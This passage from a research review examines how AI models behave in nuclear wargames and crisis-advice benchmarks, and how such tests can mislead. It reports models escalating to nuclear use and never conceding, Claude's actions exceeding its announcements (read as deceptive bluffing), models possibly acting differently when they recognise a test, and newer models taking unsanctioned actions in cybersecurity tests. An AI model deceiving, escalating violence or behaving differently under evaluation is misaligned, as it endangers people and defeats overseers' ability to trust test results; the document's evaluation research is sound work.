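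Both sides chose their moves at the same time from an escalation ladder, a list of steps in rising order of violence that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Its thirty steps run from complete surrender through diplomacy, conventional war and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned the steps values from −95 to 1,000 for the analysis, but the models received only verbal descriptions. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's chosen step with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games.

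Each model announced a step and privately chose which step to take, so Payne could measure how often they bluffed. Gemini did what it had announced about half the time, and the other two nearly three-quarters of the time. When Claude took a step low on the ladder, it had usually announced that step (84%), but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as a cunning strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. That may be right, but sorting turns by the action taken exaggerates the pattern, because even a player whose actions differed from its announcements at random would mostly go further than announced on the turns when it acted most violently.

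Accidents can also make an honest player look deceptive. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose it, but an accident turned it into all-out war. A dataset should therefore record both the step a model chose and the step the game carried out.

Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2 reached step 450, where nuclear use begins, in all eight of its plays with a deadline and in one of its six without. If deadlines made no difference and the plays were independent, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 0.3%. But the scenarios differed too. Games about a regime's survival or the fear of a first strike had deadlines, while games about a rising power challenging a declining one did not. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting partly to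 the threat to its side's survival.

### What counted as nuclear use

Payne reports tactical (battlefield) nuclear use in 95% of games, which must mean 20 of the 21. The exception appears to be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 21 is about 77% to 99%. This interval treats the games as independent, although only three models played them, and it can't be used to predict how a fourth model would behave.

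The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. Each model has fourteen plays, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

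The column for tactical use counts every step from 450 upwards, including threats such as step 850, which threatens strategic nuclear strikes, and step 950, a final warning. A model that jumped from conventional fighting straight to step 850 would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing one. Claude once explained that it chose step 850 because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use". The highest steps GPT-5.2 reached in its two standoff games were 850 and 950, so those games belong in the count only if it also used a nuclear weapon before reaching those steps.

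Accidents inflate the figures too. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only because accidents escalated its choices of steps 950 and 725. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out war.

The 95% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon. The real share may not be much lower, since the models' reasoning includes many plans for actual strikes. Payne has posted the code and full results online, so another researcher could count only the steps involving a detonation that a model chose to take.

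Another of Payne's results doesn't depend on this definition. The ladder had eight conciliatory steps, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest step any model took was a return to the starting positions, chosen 45 times. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, adds that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war, despite a reminder of how devastating it would be.

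### Models that found a way out

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected the same thing. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own aims and write their own moves. The two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons.

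A few runs of each version can't establish a rate. If no player used nuclear weapons in three runs of a version, a true rate as high as 63% would still be compatible with that result. The contrast between the versions is striking, but it needs repeating with many more games.

Finding that objectives caused the escalation would not make the models safe to consult. Red escalated when given an aggressive goal, and leaders in a crisis give their advisers goals all the time. A president who asks a model how to get an island back is telling it to settle a dispute on American terms. The finding would change the remedy, though, because staff can rewrite an instruction much more easily than a developer can retrain a model.

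### Three explanations for escalation

Panda and Reddie think models escalate mainly because of the text they are trained on. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Research on nuclear decisions mostly studies situations where leaders are already considering nuclear use. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence works only if enemies believe the threat, while the private meetings where officials question those threats stay out of the record. Strategists have also written little about how to stop a nuclear war after the first few strikes, or how to accept defeat to avoid one. Models are therefore trained on many more arguments for escalating than for stopping. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but admit that nobody knows how much each of these influences affects models.

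Their account fits the unused concessions in Payne's games well. It doesn't explain as well why the models differed. All three were presumably trained on much of the same strategy literature, yet GPT-5.2 mostly held back when there was no deadline and Claude didn't. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from later training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people consider harmless. Panda and Reddie describe this training as a possible reason models escalate, but Payne uses it mainly to explain why one model didn't.

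Payne's transcripts offer some support for League and Dawson's suspicion of stated objectives, because the scenarios pushed players to act. Claude's stated reasons for one strategic nuclear threat included the briefing's line that "this opportunity may not come again". The briefings may also have shaped what Payne calls the models' personalities. Gemini's responses described its unpredictability as a deliberate strategy, but it sometimes played the leader whom the briefing called unpredictable.

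The menu may also be a cause, since it can prompt models to consider a nuclear strike and makes choosing one as easy as choosing a diplomatic protest. But a menu alone doesn't produce near-universal nuclear use, because Rivera and colleagues also used one and their models rarely used nuclear weapons. Payne's models also never chose any of the eight concessions on their menu.

These causes could easily work together. A model could learn arguments for escalation from its training text but use them only when it has a goal to reach, and a menu could then make the most violent option easy to choose.

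### An experiment to separate them

League and Dawson propose keeping the scenario and model version fixed while varying whether players write their own moves or pick from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. They estimate that this would take a few hundred games. They argue that if escalation depends on these features, the earlier studies measured the games rather than the models.

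The design needs a third kind of objective, with Red told in some games to end the crisis without nuclear use. If the only assigned goal is to settle the dispute on Red's terms, a tester can't tell whether models escalate because they were given any goal at all or because that goal is aggressive.

The design also doesn't vary training text, which is harder to change because nobody can remove books from a finished model. A tester can instead take three copies of an open-weight model and further train one on writing about deterrence, one on the same amount of writing about ending wars and accepting losses, and one on unrelated text. The third copy is a control, because any extra training might change how a model plays.

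Changing the language of the game is easier. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and asks whether cultural associations in another language's text can strengthen restraint. This is a less precise test, because safety training also works better in some languages than in others. If a model showed more restraint in Japanese, the cause might be what Japanese writers have said about nuclear weapons or how well the model's safety training works in Japanese.

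With two move formats, three objectives and three copies of the model, there are eighteen versions of the game. The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of escalation | Expected pattern of nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Training text | Highest in the copy trained on deterrence, whatever the objective or format |
| Stated objectives | Higher when Red must settle the dispute on its terms, lower when it must end the crisis |
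| Menus | Higher with a menu than with free-form moves, whatever the objective |

Twenty games of each version would make 360 in total. Since every game counts towards all three comparisons, there would be 180 games for each format, 120 for each objective and 120 for each copy. Telling a 20% rate of nuclear use from a 40% rate takes about 80 games per group, so 360 games would be enough to detect a difference that large. Testing whether the causes strengthen one another, for instance whether deterrence writing matters only when Red has an aggressive goal, would take about four times as many games, which is feasible with models but not with human teams.

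The same fixed rules should decide outcomes in both formats, because AI rulings on free-form moves can change from one run to the next. The people who judge whether a written order amounts to nuclear use shouldn't know which format it came from.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the same logic in a much simpler game with three AI players. It changes only the rule that determines who suffers the consequences, so it can attribute any difference in behaviour to that rule. The simpler game is less realistic, because the players can't communicate or form alliances.

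### Different levels, similar changes

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* tests models in a controlled game. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the results for a player are attacking while the others do nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while being attacked. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played four versions of the game twenty times, for 320 games in total.

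In the basic version, two players don't know how many rounds there will be and can't communicate. Each of the other versions changes one feature. The table shows the share of games that ended in war, with Sonnet separated from the other three models:

| Version | All four models | Sonnet | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 65% | 0% | 87% |
| Three players instead of two | 81% | 30% | 98% |
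| Players know there are ten rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Players can send public messages | 43% | 0% | 57% |

The 65% mostly reflects which models the researcher happened to choose. A fifth model that behaved like Sonnet would have lowered it to 52%. Quoting either number as the rate at which AI starts wars would be a mistake.

The changes between versions of the game are more consistent. Adding a third player or a known ending led to more war overall, including in Sonnet's games. Letting players send messages led to less, except in Sonnet's games, where there were no wars to prevent. The model, the basic instructions and the order of the payoffs stay the same, so much of the bias they introduce cancels out when versions are compared, as it can with human players. The finding that these models attack less when players can talk is therefore better supported than any of the percentages.

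The changes are consistent in direction but not in size. Announcing ten rounds added 100 percentage points to Sonnet's war rate and 13 to the other models' combined rate, which was already too high to rise much. Payne's tournament has the same limitation. Because 20 of its 21 games crossed the nuclear threshold, a designer can hardly use it to detect anything that makes crossing more likely.

A comparison can also change more than the designer intended. Adding a third player adds another potential attacker, so more games would end in war even if nobody behaved differently. The share of players who attack is therefore a better measure for this comparison than the share of games that end in war. Here the share who attacked rose from 49% to 62%, so the players did change their behaviour.

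Finally, a consistent change may come from something the models have read. Game theory textbooks explain that when everyone knows which round is last, each player has a reason to attack in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Gemini worked through this argument step by step before attacking, and 60 of the 80 wars in the ten-round version began in the first round. League and Dawson saw a simpler kind of repetition in some Napoleonic games, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. An effect that depends on a familiar argument may disappear in a crisis unlike the textbook examples.

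### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A game with countries called State Alpha and State Beta, numbered turns and a list of steps up to all-out nuclear war does not look much like a request from a real government. A model that recognises the game might be more cautious than it would be in a real crisis, because developers reward caution in tests. It might also be more reckless, because its training data includes many games and novels in which people use nuclear weapons and nobody is really hurt.

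In Chupilkin's experiment, the sentence about being tested for alignment with human values affected some models much more than others. It lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's average willingness to start a war by 5 points out of 100, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's by 27, to almost exactly zero. With scores that low, a tester who included the sentence could learn almost nothing about what makes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview more or less willing to fight.

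The sentence also changed how much ratings differed between scenarios. Without it, raising the chance of success from low to high increased willingness to start a war by 1.14 standard deviations, a measure that adjusts for how widely each model's ratings varied. With it, the increase was 0.79. The effect of public support at home halved, from 0.60 to 0.30. The influence of concern about civilian deaths barely changed, and it became the largest for many models mainly because the other effects shrank. A tester who used only the version with the sentence would underestimate how much a high chance of success increases models' willingness to start a war. Comparing conditions therefore doesn't fully solve the problem of evaluation awareness, although the main effects had the same direction with and without the sentence.

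Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive. The sentence mentions human values, and a model could reasonably take that as a hint about what to prioritise. It is also much more explicit than the clues in an ordinary wargame, so the size of the effect could be quite different in such a game.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether newer models are improving. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that newer Anthropic models took fewer unsanctioned actions in cybersecurity tests. The investigators couldn't tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at noticing tests. Cybersecurity tasks are very different from diplomacy, but a falling rate of nuclear use from one model version to the next could have the same two explanations.

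A tester can present the same crisis as a safety test, a game, a staff exercise and an ordinary request for advice, then report the results for each. Large differences would show that the label affects the model's decisions. It would be encouraging if the differences were small, but not conclusive, because the model might recognize all four as tests. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test also helps, though a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

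### Whether these games can certify a model

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-ended wargames with language models can expose failures but can't establish that a model is safe. They worry most about games in which a model's words determine both what a player tries and what then happens in the simulated world. They list five failure modes, and one example can illustrate them all.

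Suppose a planning staff has one model play two governments and the umpire in a test of a blockade plan. The umpire announces that the blockade has caused a panic, and nobody can find out why it ruled that way (adjudication opacity). The ruling starts a war that neither government chose (escalation-through-adjudication). The governments begin to reason alike because the same model writes for both (role collapse). Neither tries an unusual move that a real opponent might try (failure of strategic imagination). The staff then report that "the wargame" supports a first strike, which makes one model's output look like the result of an impartial exercise (decision laundering).

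Matlin and Riedl conclude that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Until one exists, they would use the games only as stress tests of AI systems that might influence decisions.

Developers have good reason to treat failures and successes differently. A model that orders a strike after misreading a warning gives them something to investigate. If a model gets through 300 games without ordering one, they learn only that the rate is probably below 1% in that game with that wording, and the model may have known it was playing a game. Failures need checking too, because an aggressive objective might have produced the strike, and a developer who retrained the model without checking for this might fix the wrong thing.

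The best reply to Matlin and Riedl is that human wargames have never met their standard. Governments have long used games with unexplained rulings, too few plays and players who thought alike, without anyone asking for a safety case. League and Dawson say that AI players should be judged against human players, not perfection. They also expect people and AI to increasingly make decisions together, in which case a game without AI would leave out part of the decision-making. A safety case also needs evidence, and for a nuclear crisis, games in which an opponent responds are among the few sources.

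This reply is persuasive about including such games in a safety case, which Matlin and Riedl's position allows, but it is a weaker defence of using the games' results to choose a military plan. A human game at least records people making decisions, while a thousand games with one model may all repeat the same bias. League and Dawson make this point themselves, comparing such repetition to weighing a steak again and again with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

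A government could still use the games for a narrower decision, such as which of two models to reject. If one model uses nuclear weapons far more often than the other across different objectives, move formats and descriptions of the exercise, that is a good reason not to give it to a crisis team. The result would apply only to the versions tested. A newer version may behave differently, so *Institutional Red-Teaming* pairs certification with a duty to recertify.

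## Evaluating a model when no answer is known to be right

When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can still measure what a model tends to recommend and how easily its recommendations change. Judging whether the recommendations are good is much harder because it requires a substitute for the right answer. Researchers have tried several substitutes, but a model that gives poor advice can pass a test based on each of them.

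### 380,560 answers about nuclear policy

Jensen and colleagues built their nuclear benchmark at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) with Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. They turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different countries in the role of Actor A and adding sentences to some versions. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times.

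The 76 escalation scenarios are about how far a nuclear-armed country should go in a crisis. The other 75 are about whether a country should cooperate with an arms control agreement, how strongly it should intervene against another state's nuclear programme, or whether it should build nuclear weapons itself. The table covers only the escalation scenarios.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five answers agree | Five answers mix nuclear and non-nuclear |
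|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |

The researchers collected the answers between July and October 2026, and newer models exist.

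Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Models that held back in a crisis were not always cooperative on arms control. Claude rarely chose a nuclear option in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other models. GLM and Gemini declined about 70% of the time, although only GLM was among the most forceful in a crisis. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of which models suit nuclear decision support.

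Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99% of its answers to that question. Each of these prompts also contained a sentence about local opinion, typically that some officials objected because a bomb would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No version left that sentence out, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from it rather than from a firm norm against building the weapons.

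### Averaging by scenario

Jensen and colleagues calculate the rate of nuclear answers for each scenario and then average those rates. Some scenarios fit many pairs of countries and others only a few, so a simple average over all answers would mostly reflect the scenarios with the most prompts. Suppose one scenario produces 200 answers, 80 of them nuclear, and another produces 20, one of them nuclear. The scenario rates are 40% and 5%, which average to 22.5%, while pooling all the answers gives 37%.

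One study tested whether two models differed by shuffling their names among the answers to each scenario 10,000 times and counting how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly in escalation, but none differed significantly on building nuclear weapons.

The shuffling leaves the scenarios fixed. It shows that the models differ on these 76 scenarios, but not that they would rank in the same order on 76 new ones. The confidence intervals are a better guide to their ranking on new scenarios, because the researchers calculated them by resampling whole scenarios.

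### Asking the same question again

Language models sometimes favor an option because of its position in the list. Jensen and colleagues therefore shuffled the options each time they asked a question, then counted answers by meaning instead of by letter. If position made no difference, models would pick each of the five positions in an escalation question 20% of the time. The actual shares ranged from about 17% to 23%.

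Arms control questions have only two options, and Llama picked the second one 65% of the time. The researchers don't regard the position effects as a major concern, which is reasonable for escalation but understates the problem for arms control. If each answer either followed position alone or ignored it, about three in ten followed position. Random ordering stops those answers from favouring either policy, but they still pull Llama's cooperation rate towards 50%.

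Across all eight models, all five answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time. Even a model that gave its usual answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt would have all five match no more often (0.845^5 = 43%), but at least four of its answers would match on about 83% of prompts. The real figure was 67%. This suggests that consistency varies by prompt, with answers nearly always the same on some prompts and close to evenly split on others. An official who asks only once can't tell which kind of prompt it was.

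For 24% of escalation prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. DeepSeek's answers were mixed in this way most often, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from such prompts. Much of its high nuclear rate therefore reflects inconsistency. Gemini was by far the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

Part of the disagreement may come from shuffling the options, since their order could differ between runs. To separate the effect of order from other variation, a tester can ask the question five times with the options in one fixed order and five times with them in different orders.

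### Changing the country and the menu

The rate of nuclear threat or use depended heavily on which country the models advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. GLM's rate for North Korea was 55%. Claude's rate was about 14% for both North Korea and France, and was highest for Pakistan (16%).

Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use on purpose. Another reason may be that the model is partly predicting what Pyongyang would do, even though the prompt asks for a recommendation. Asking each question twice, once for advice and once for a prediction, would show whether the model distinguishes them.

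Added pressure had less effect. One version of each escalation prompt included two extra sentences, one describing the threat as existential and the other raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Together they raised the nuclear rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. The existential sentence never appeared alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

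The researchers also checked whether their options left out answers models would prefer. They reran 17 of the scenarios with "None of the above" added and asked any model that chose it to describe its alternative. In the escalation scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine several measures. The two experts who wrote the scenarios then matched each alternative to the nearest original option without knowing which model proposed it. Across all four subjects, at least one expert matched 28 of the 40 alternatives to the answer the model usually gave, though both did so for only 20.

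The check raises more doubt about the arms control results. Models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original menu offered only cooperation or refusal. GLM declined to cooperate 72% of the time, but in many of those cases it might have accepted a better treaty. A designer could fix this by adding an option to cooperate conditionally.

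An earlier test of foreign-policy advice by CSIS and Scale AI showed how much a model's choice can depend on the options it is given. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. It tested seven models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Gemini was one of the more aggressive models when it had to choose between using force and not using it, but when it could also threaten force, it mostly chose that.

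When given two options, Gemini, Qwen and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, and no model did so for China, India or Russia. This looks like the reverse of the nuclear results, but the nuclear rate excludes conventional force. A model could easily recommend more conventional force and fewer nuclear threats to the country with the strongest conventional military. The models and scenarios also differed between the two sets of results. Neither result supports a general claim that models favour force for one country.

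### Changing the language

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advise Alpha, the only nuclear power in a fictional contest over a resource. Nine rounds of escalation are scripted, and the model chooses only the last move. A nuclear launch wins immediately, and Alpha's rival can't retaliate. The prompt sets winning as the goal and includes nothing about civilians or ethics. Each model plays each situation 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

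The table shows how often two of the models launched.

| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% | 53% | 13% |

The other two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, also launched less often in Japanese. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every situation and language.

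A follow-up test with Sonnet, in the situation where Alpha was winning easily, varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to use Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched 80% of the time. The language of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. Sonnet often wrote about civilian lives and moral cost when reasoning in Japanese, and did so less in English. In the 13 English runs where it did, it launched only once. This doesn't show that the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produced both together.

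The same test had a more worrying result for anyone who evaluates models: telling Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English changed its launch rate more than switching from English to Japanese did. Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs without any instruction about language, and in 93% with the instruction, even though it was presumably reasoning in English anyway.

Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so its word choice could explain some of the difference, though not the drop when the English prompt stayed the same. The scenario is also extreme, since it is a board game with an order to win and no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs here but chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, which ask for policy advice. Neither figure alone describes what GPT-5.2 tends to do about nuclear weapons.

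### Advice in the model's own words

Officials are more likely to ask a model for written advice than to ask it to pick one of five options. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let models write their recommendations freely in a modified version of the US-China game by Lamparth and colleagues. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have long since replaced.

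The researchers collected 20 answers to the same briefing and compared all 190 pairs with software that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. Identical texts score 0 for inconsistency and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the scores in between, they altered some ordinary texts. Swapping in synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in content.

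All five models scored above that level. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer recommended holding talks through the United Nations and withdrawing the damaged destroyer. The second recommended a hotline to the other government, $200 million for automated defences, and permission to use flares and sound cannons.

Rewording the briefing also changed the advice. For this test, Shrivastava and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' word choice, so that only the briefing's wording could change the answers. The OpenAI models became more consistent, but their answers still differed by more than synonyms or sentence order. Turning off randomness is therefore not enough to make advice dependable, because two staff officers will rarely phrase a question the same way.

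The score can miss important differences between crisis plans. A plan to fire on a ship and a plan not to fire can share almost every word, so the software might rate them as more similar than two harmless plans written in different styles. A tester should also record a few decisions from each answer, such as whether it allows the first shot, and count how often those decisions change between answers. If an AI judge records the decisions, the tester should also measure how consistent the judge is.

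### An answer key from experts

Measuring tendencies shows that two models give different advice, but not which advice is better. The most familiar way to judge the quality of advice is to grade it against experts' answers.

Employers have long done this with situational judgement tests. A candidate reads about a problem at work and picks or rates possible responses, and experienced staff usually provide the answer key. In 2007 the psychologist Michael McDaniel and colleagues combined 118 results from nearly 25,000 people and estimated a correlation of 0.26 between test scores and job performance, after allowing for errors in the performance ratings. With a correlation of that size, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers is the better performer about 58% of the time. That is useful to an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, but it would be weak evidence for trusting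 one adviser with a nuclear crisis.

Even that link may not hold for AI, because the researchers measured it in people. Someone who scores well may also be conscientious and quick to learn, which helps at work in ways the test doesn't measure. A model can score well without having either trait. In 2024, Justin Mittelstädt and colleagues gave a test of social situations to 276 people and five chatbots, and three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people. Nobody has shown that chatbots with higher scores on such tests give better advice, and for nuclear crises there are no performance ratings that could show it.

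An expert key is useful for catching advice that no competent official would give, such as ignoring an ally's treaty commitments, but less useful for checking whether the model has understood the situation. In 2015, Stefan Krumm and colleagues removed the situation descriptions from several judgement tests, leaving only the possible responses. For between 43% and 71% of the questions, this made no significant difference to how well people did. A model could likewise pass a crisis test by always choosing the response that sounds most measured. Testers should give the model the options without the scenario and discard any question that it still gets right far more often than chance.

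Designers who build an answer key from expert judgments could keep only the questions on which, say, 80% of experts agree, but they would lose the hard cases in which an official would most want advice. If they keep those cases, a model loses marks for giving a minority answer that may be right. The key also contains any mistake that most of the experts share, and a model that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

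An answer key can also come from a formula. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios written by GPT-5.1, each with two sides, two actions per side and a numerical payoff for every outcome. It counts an action as right if it leads to the highest combined payoff for the two sides. Fifteen models chose such actions 61% of the time on average. In scenarios built like the prisoner's dilemma, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 chose them 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time.

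This key is consistent and easy to produce, but the formula builds in a judgment about whose interests count. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better for itself by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does. A model that advises one government according to that government's own payoffs will therefore get every one of those scenarios wrong, while a model that always recommends cooperation will get them all right without weighing the details. The test measures concern for both sides' welfare, which may be what a developer wants to know, but not skill at advising a government whose rival may cheat.

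### Checking whether the answers fit together

Testers can find some of a model's mistakes without knowing the right answers, by checking whether its answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such checks on questions that people can't grade. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives a lower chance, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

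Suppose a model gives these answers about a dispute over an island, each in a separate conversation:

- The chance of a blockade this month is 30%.
- If there is a blockade, the chance that the two navies exchange fire this month is 40%.
- The chance of both a blockade and an exchange of fire this month is 20%.
- The chance of an exchange of fire this month, with or without a blockade, is 15%.

The first two answers imply that the chance of both events is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%, so the third answer conflicts with them. It also conflicts with the fourth, because an exchange of fire during a blockade can't be more likely than an exchange of fire in general. An official who asked only the third question would get an estimate two-thirds higher than 12%.

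A tester also needs to know how serious a contradiction is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure it by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event a probability of *p* and gives its not happening a probability of *q*, the size of the violation is:

*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

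When *p* and *q* add up to 1, *V* is 0. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing. Probabilities of 1% and 89% also miss the correct total by ten points, but they give 0.057. This is helpful for questions about nuclear war, where wavering between a risk of 1% and 11% is a much more important error than wavering between 40% and 50%.

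Fluri and colleagues ran four checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now far behind the best models. GPT-4 seriously contradicted itself on 11% of paired questions about whether an event would or would not happen, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5. But it failed 59% of the time on a harder check that linked conditional probabilities. Prompting GPT-4 to think about the opposite question before answering reduced failures on the paired questions to 3%, but did not make the model consistent in general. Failures rose from 13% to 17% on reworded questions and from 59% to 69% on the conditional check.

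There is evidence that more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. Paleka and colleagues gave models sets of related questions about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, and found that consistency correlated with accuracy, at above 0.9 for some checks. However, they left out forecasters that did worse than guessing, and few of the questions are likely to have resembled a nuclear crisis. They also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had been corrected for, but not on others, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate. Consistency may therefore be a poor sign of accuracy in a model trained to be consistent.

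A model can easily pass consistency checks and still give bad advice if its errors are consistent with each other. For example, it could answer 0% to every question about whether a government will go to war and 100% to every question about whether it will stay at peace. Those answers would satisfy every consistency rule, but relying on them in a crisis would be harmful.

A model that fails a check may still be a better adviser than a person. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but in 0.09% of test positions it moved the program's evaluation by more than a quarter of the full scale. A contradiction is a reason to distrust that answer, but to judge the model, testers have to compare how often it contradicts itself with how often human advisers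 do.

The rules of probability apply in any scenario, but rules that advice should always follow are harder to find. An adviser could reasonably become more cautious as the danger of nuclear war grows, so milder advice in response to a graver threat is not necessarily a mistake. A check should use only rules that people on both sides of the policy argument accept, such as that the advice should stay the same when the scenario lists the same facts in a different order.

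### Nearby questions that do get answered

Many smaller questions around a crisis have answers within weeks, although nobody can check a forecast about a nuclear exchange. Examples include whether North Korea will test a long-range missile in the next 60 days, whether the two foreign ministers will meet before the end of the month, and whether either side will call up reserves.

Testers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)². The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the events happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular case. A model's score means little until it is compared with this baseline. A score of 0.040, for example, is only about 16% lower.

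Rare events also make the score depend on very few cases. Two hundred questions with a 5% base rate contain about ten events, so a model that by chance gave high probabilities to two or three of them could look much better than the others.

These questions catch models that are out of date, overconfident or ignorant of how governments normally behave. They are also hard to cheat on, provided the events come after the training cutoff and the model can't search for the outcome. They are least useful for testing what an official would worry about, which is whether the model can recognize a real threat. A model that has learned that most threats come to nothing will do well for years and then do badly when a threat is real.

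Evidence from human forecasters supports this caution. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people forecast both short-term events and the risk of catastrophes this century. Once the short-term questions were resolved, the organisers found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how much catastrophic risk they foresaw. Short-term accuracy therefore couldn't show whose long-term forecasts to believe.

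Good forecasts don't guarantee good advice. A model could correctly predict that a blockade will lead to shooting and still recommend the blockade. A tester can partly check for this by asking the model to predict the outcome of each option and comparing those predictions with its recommendation. If the president's first priority is to protect American lives, and the model recommends the option for which it predicts the most American deaths, the advice is flawed even if nobody knows whether the predictions are right.

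### Rewarding predictions of what others will say

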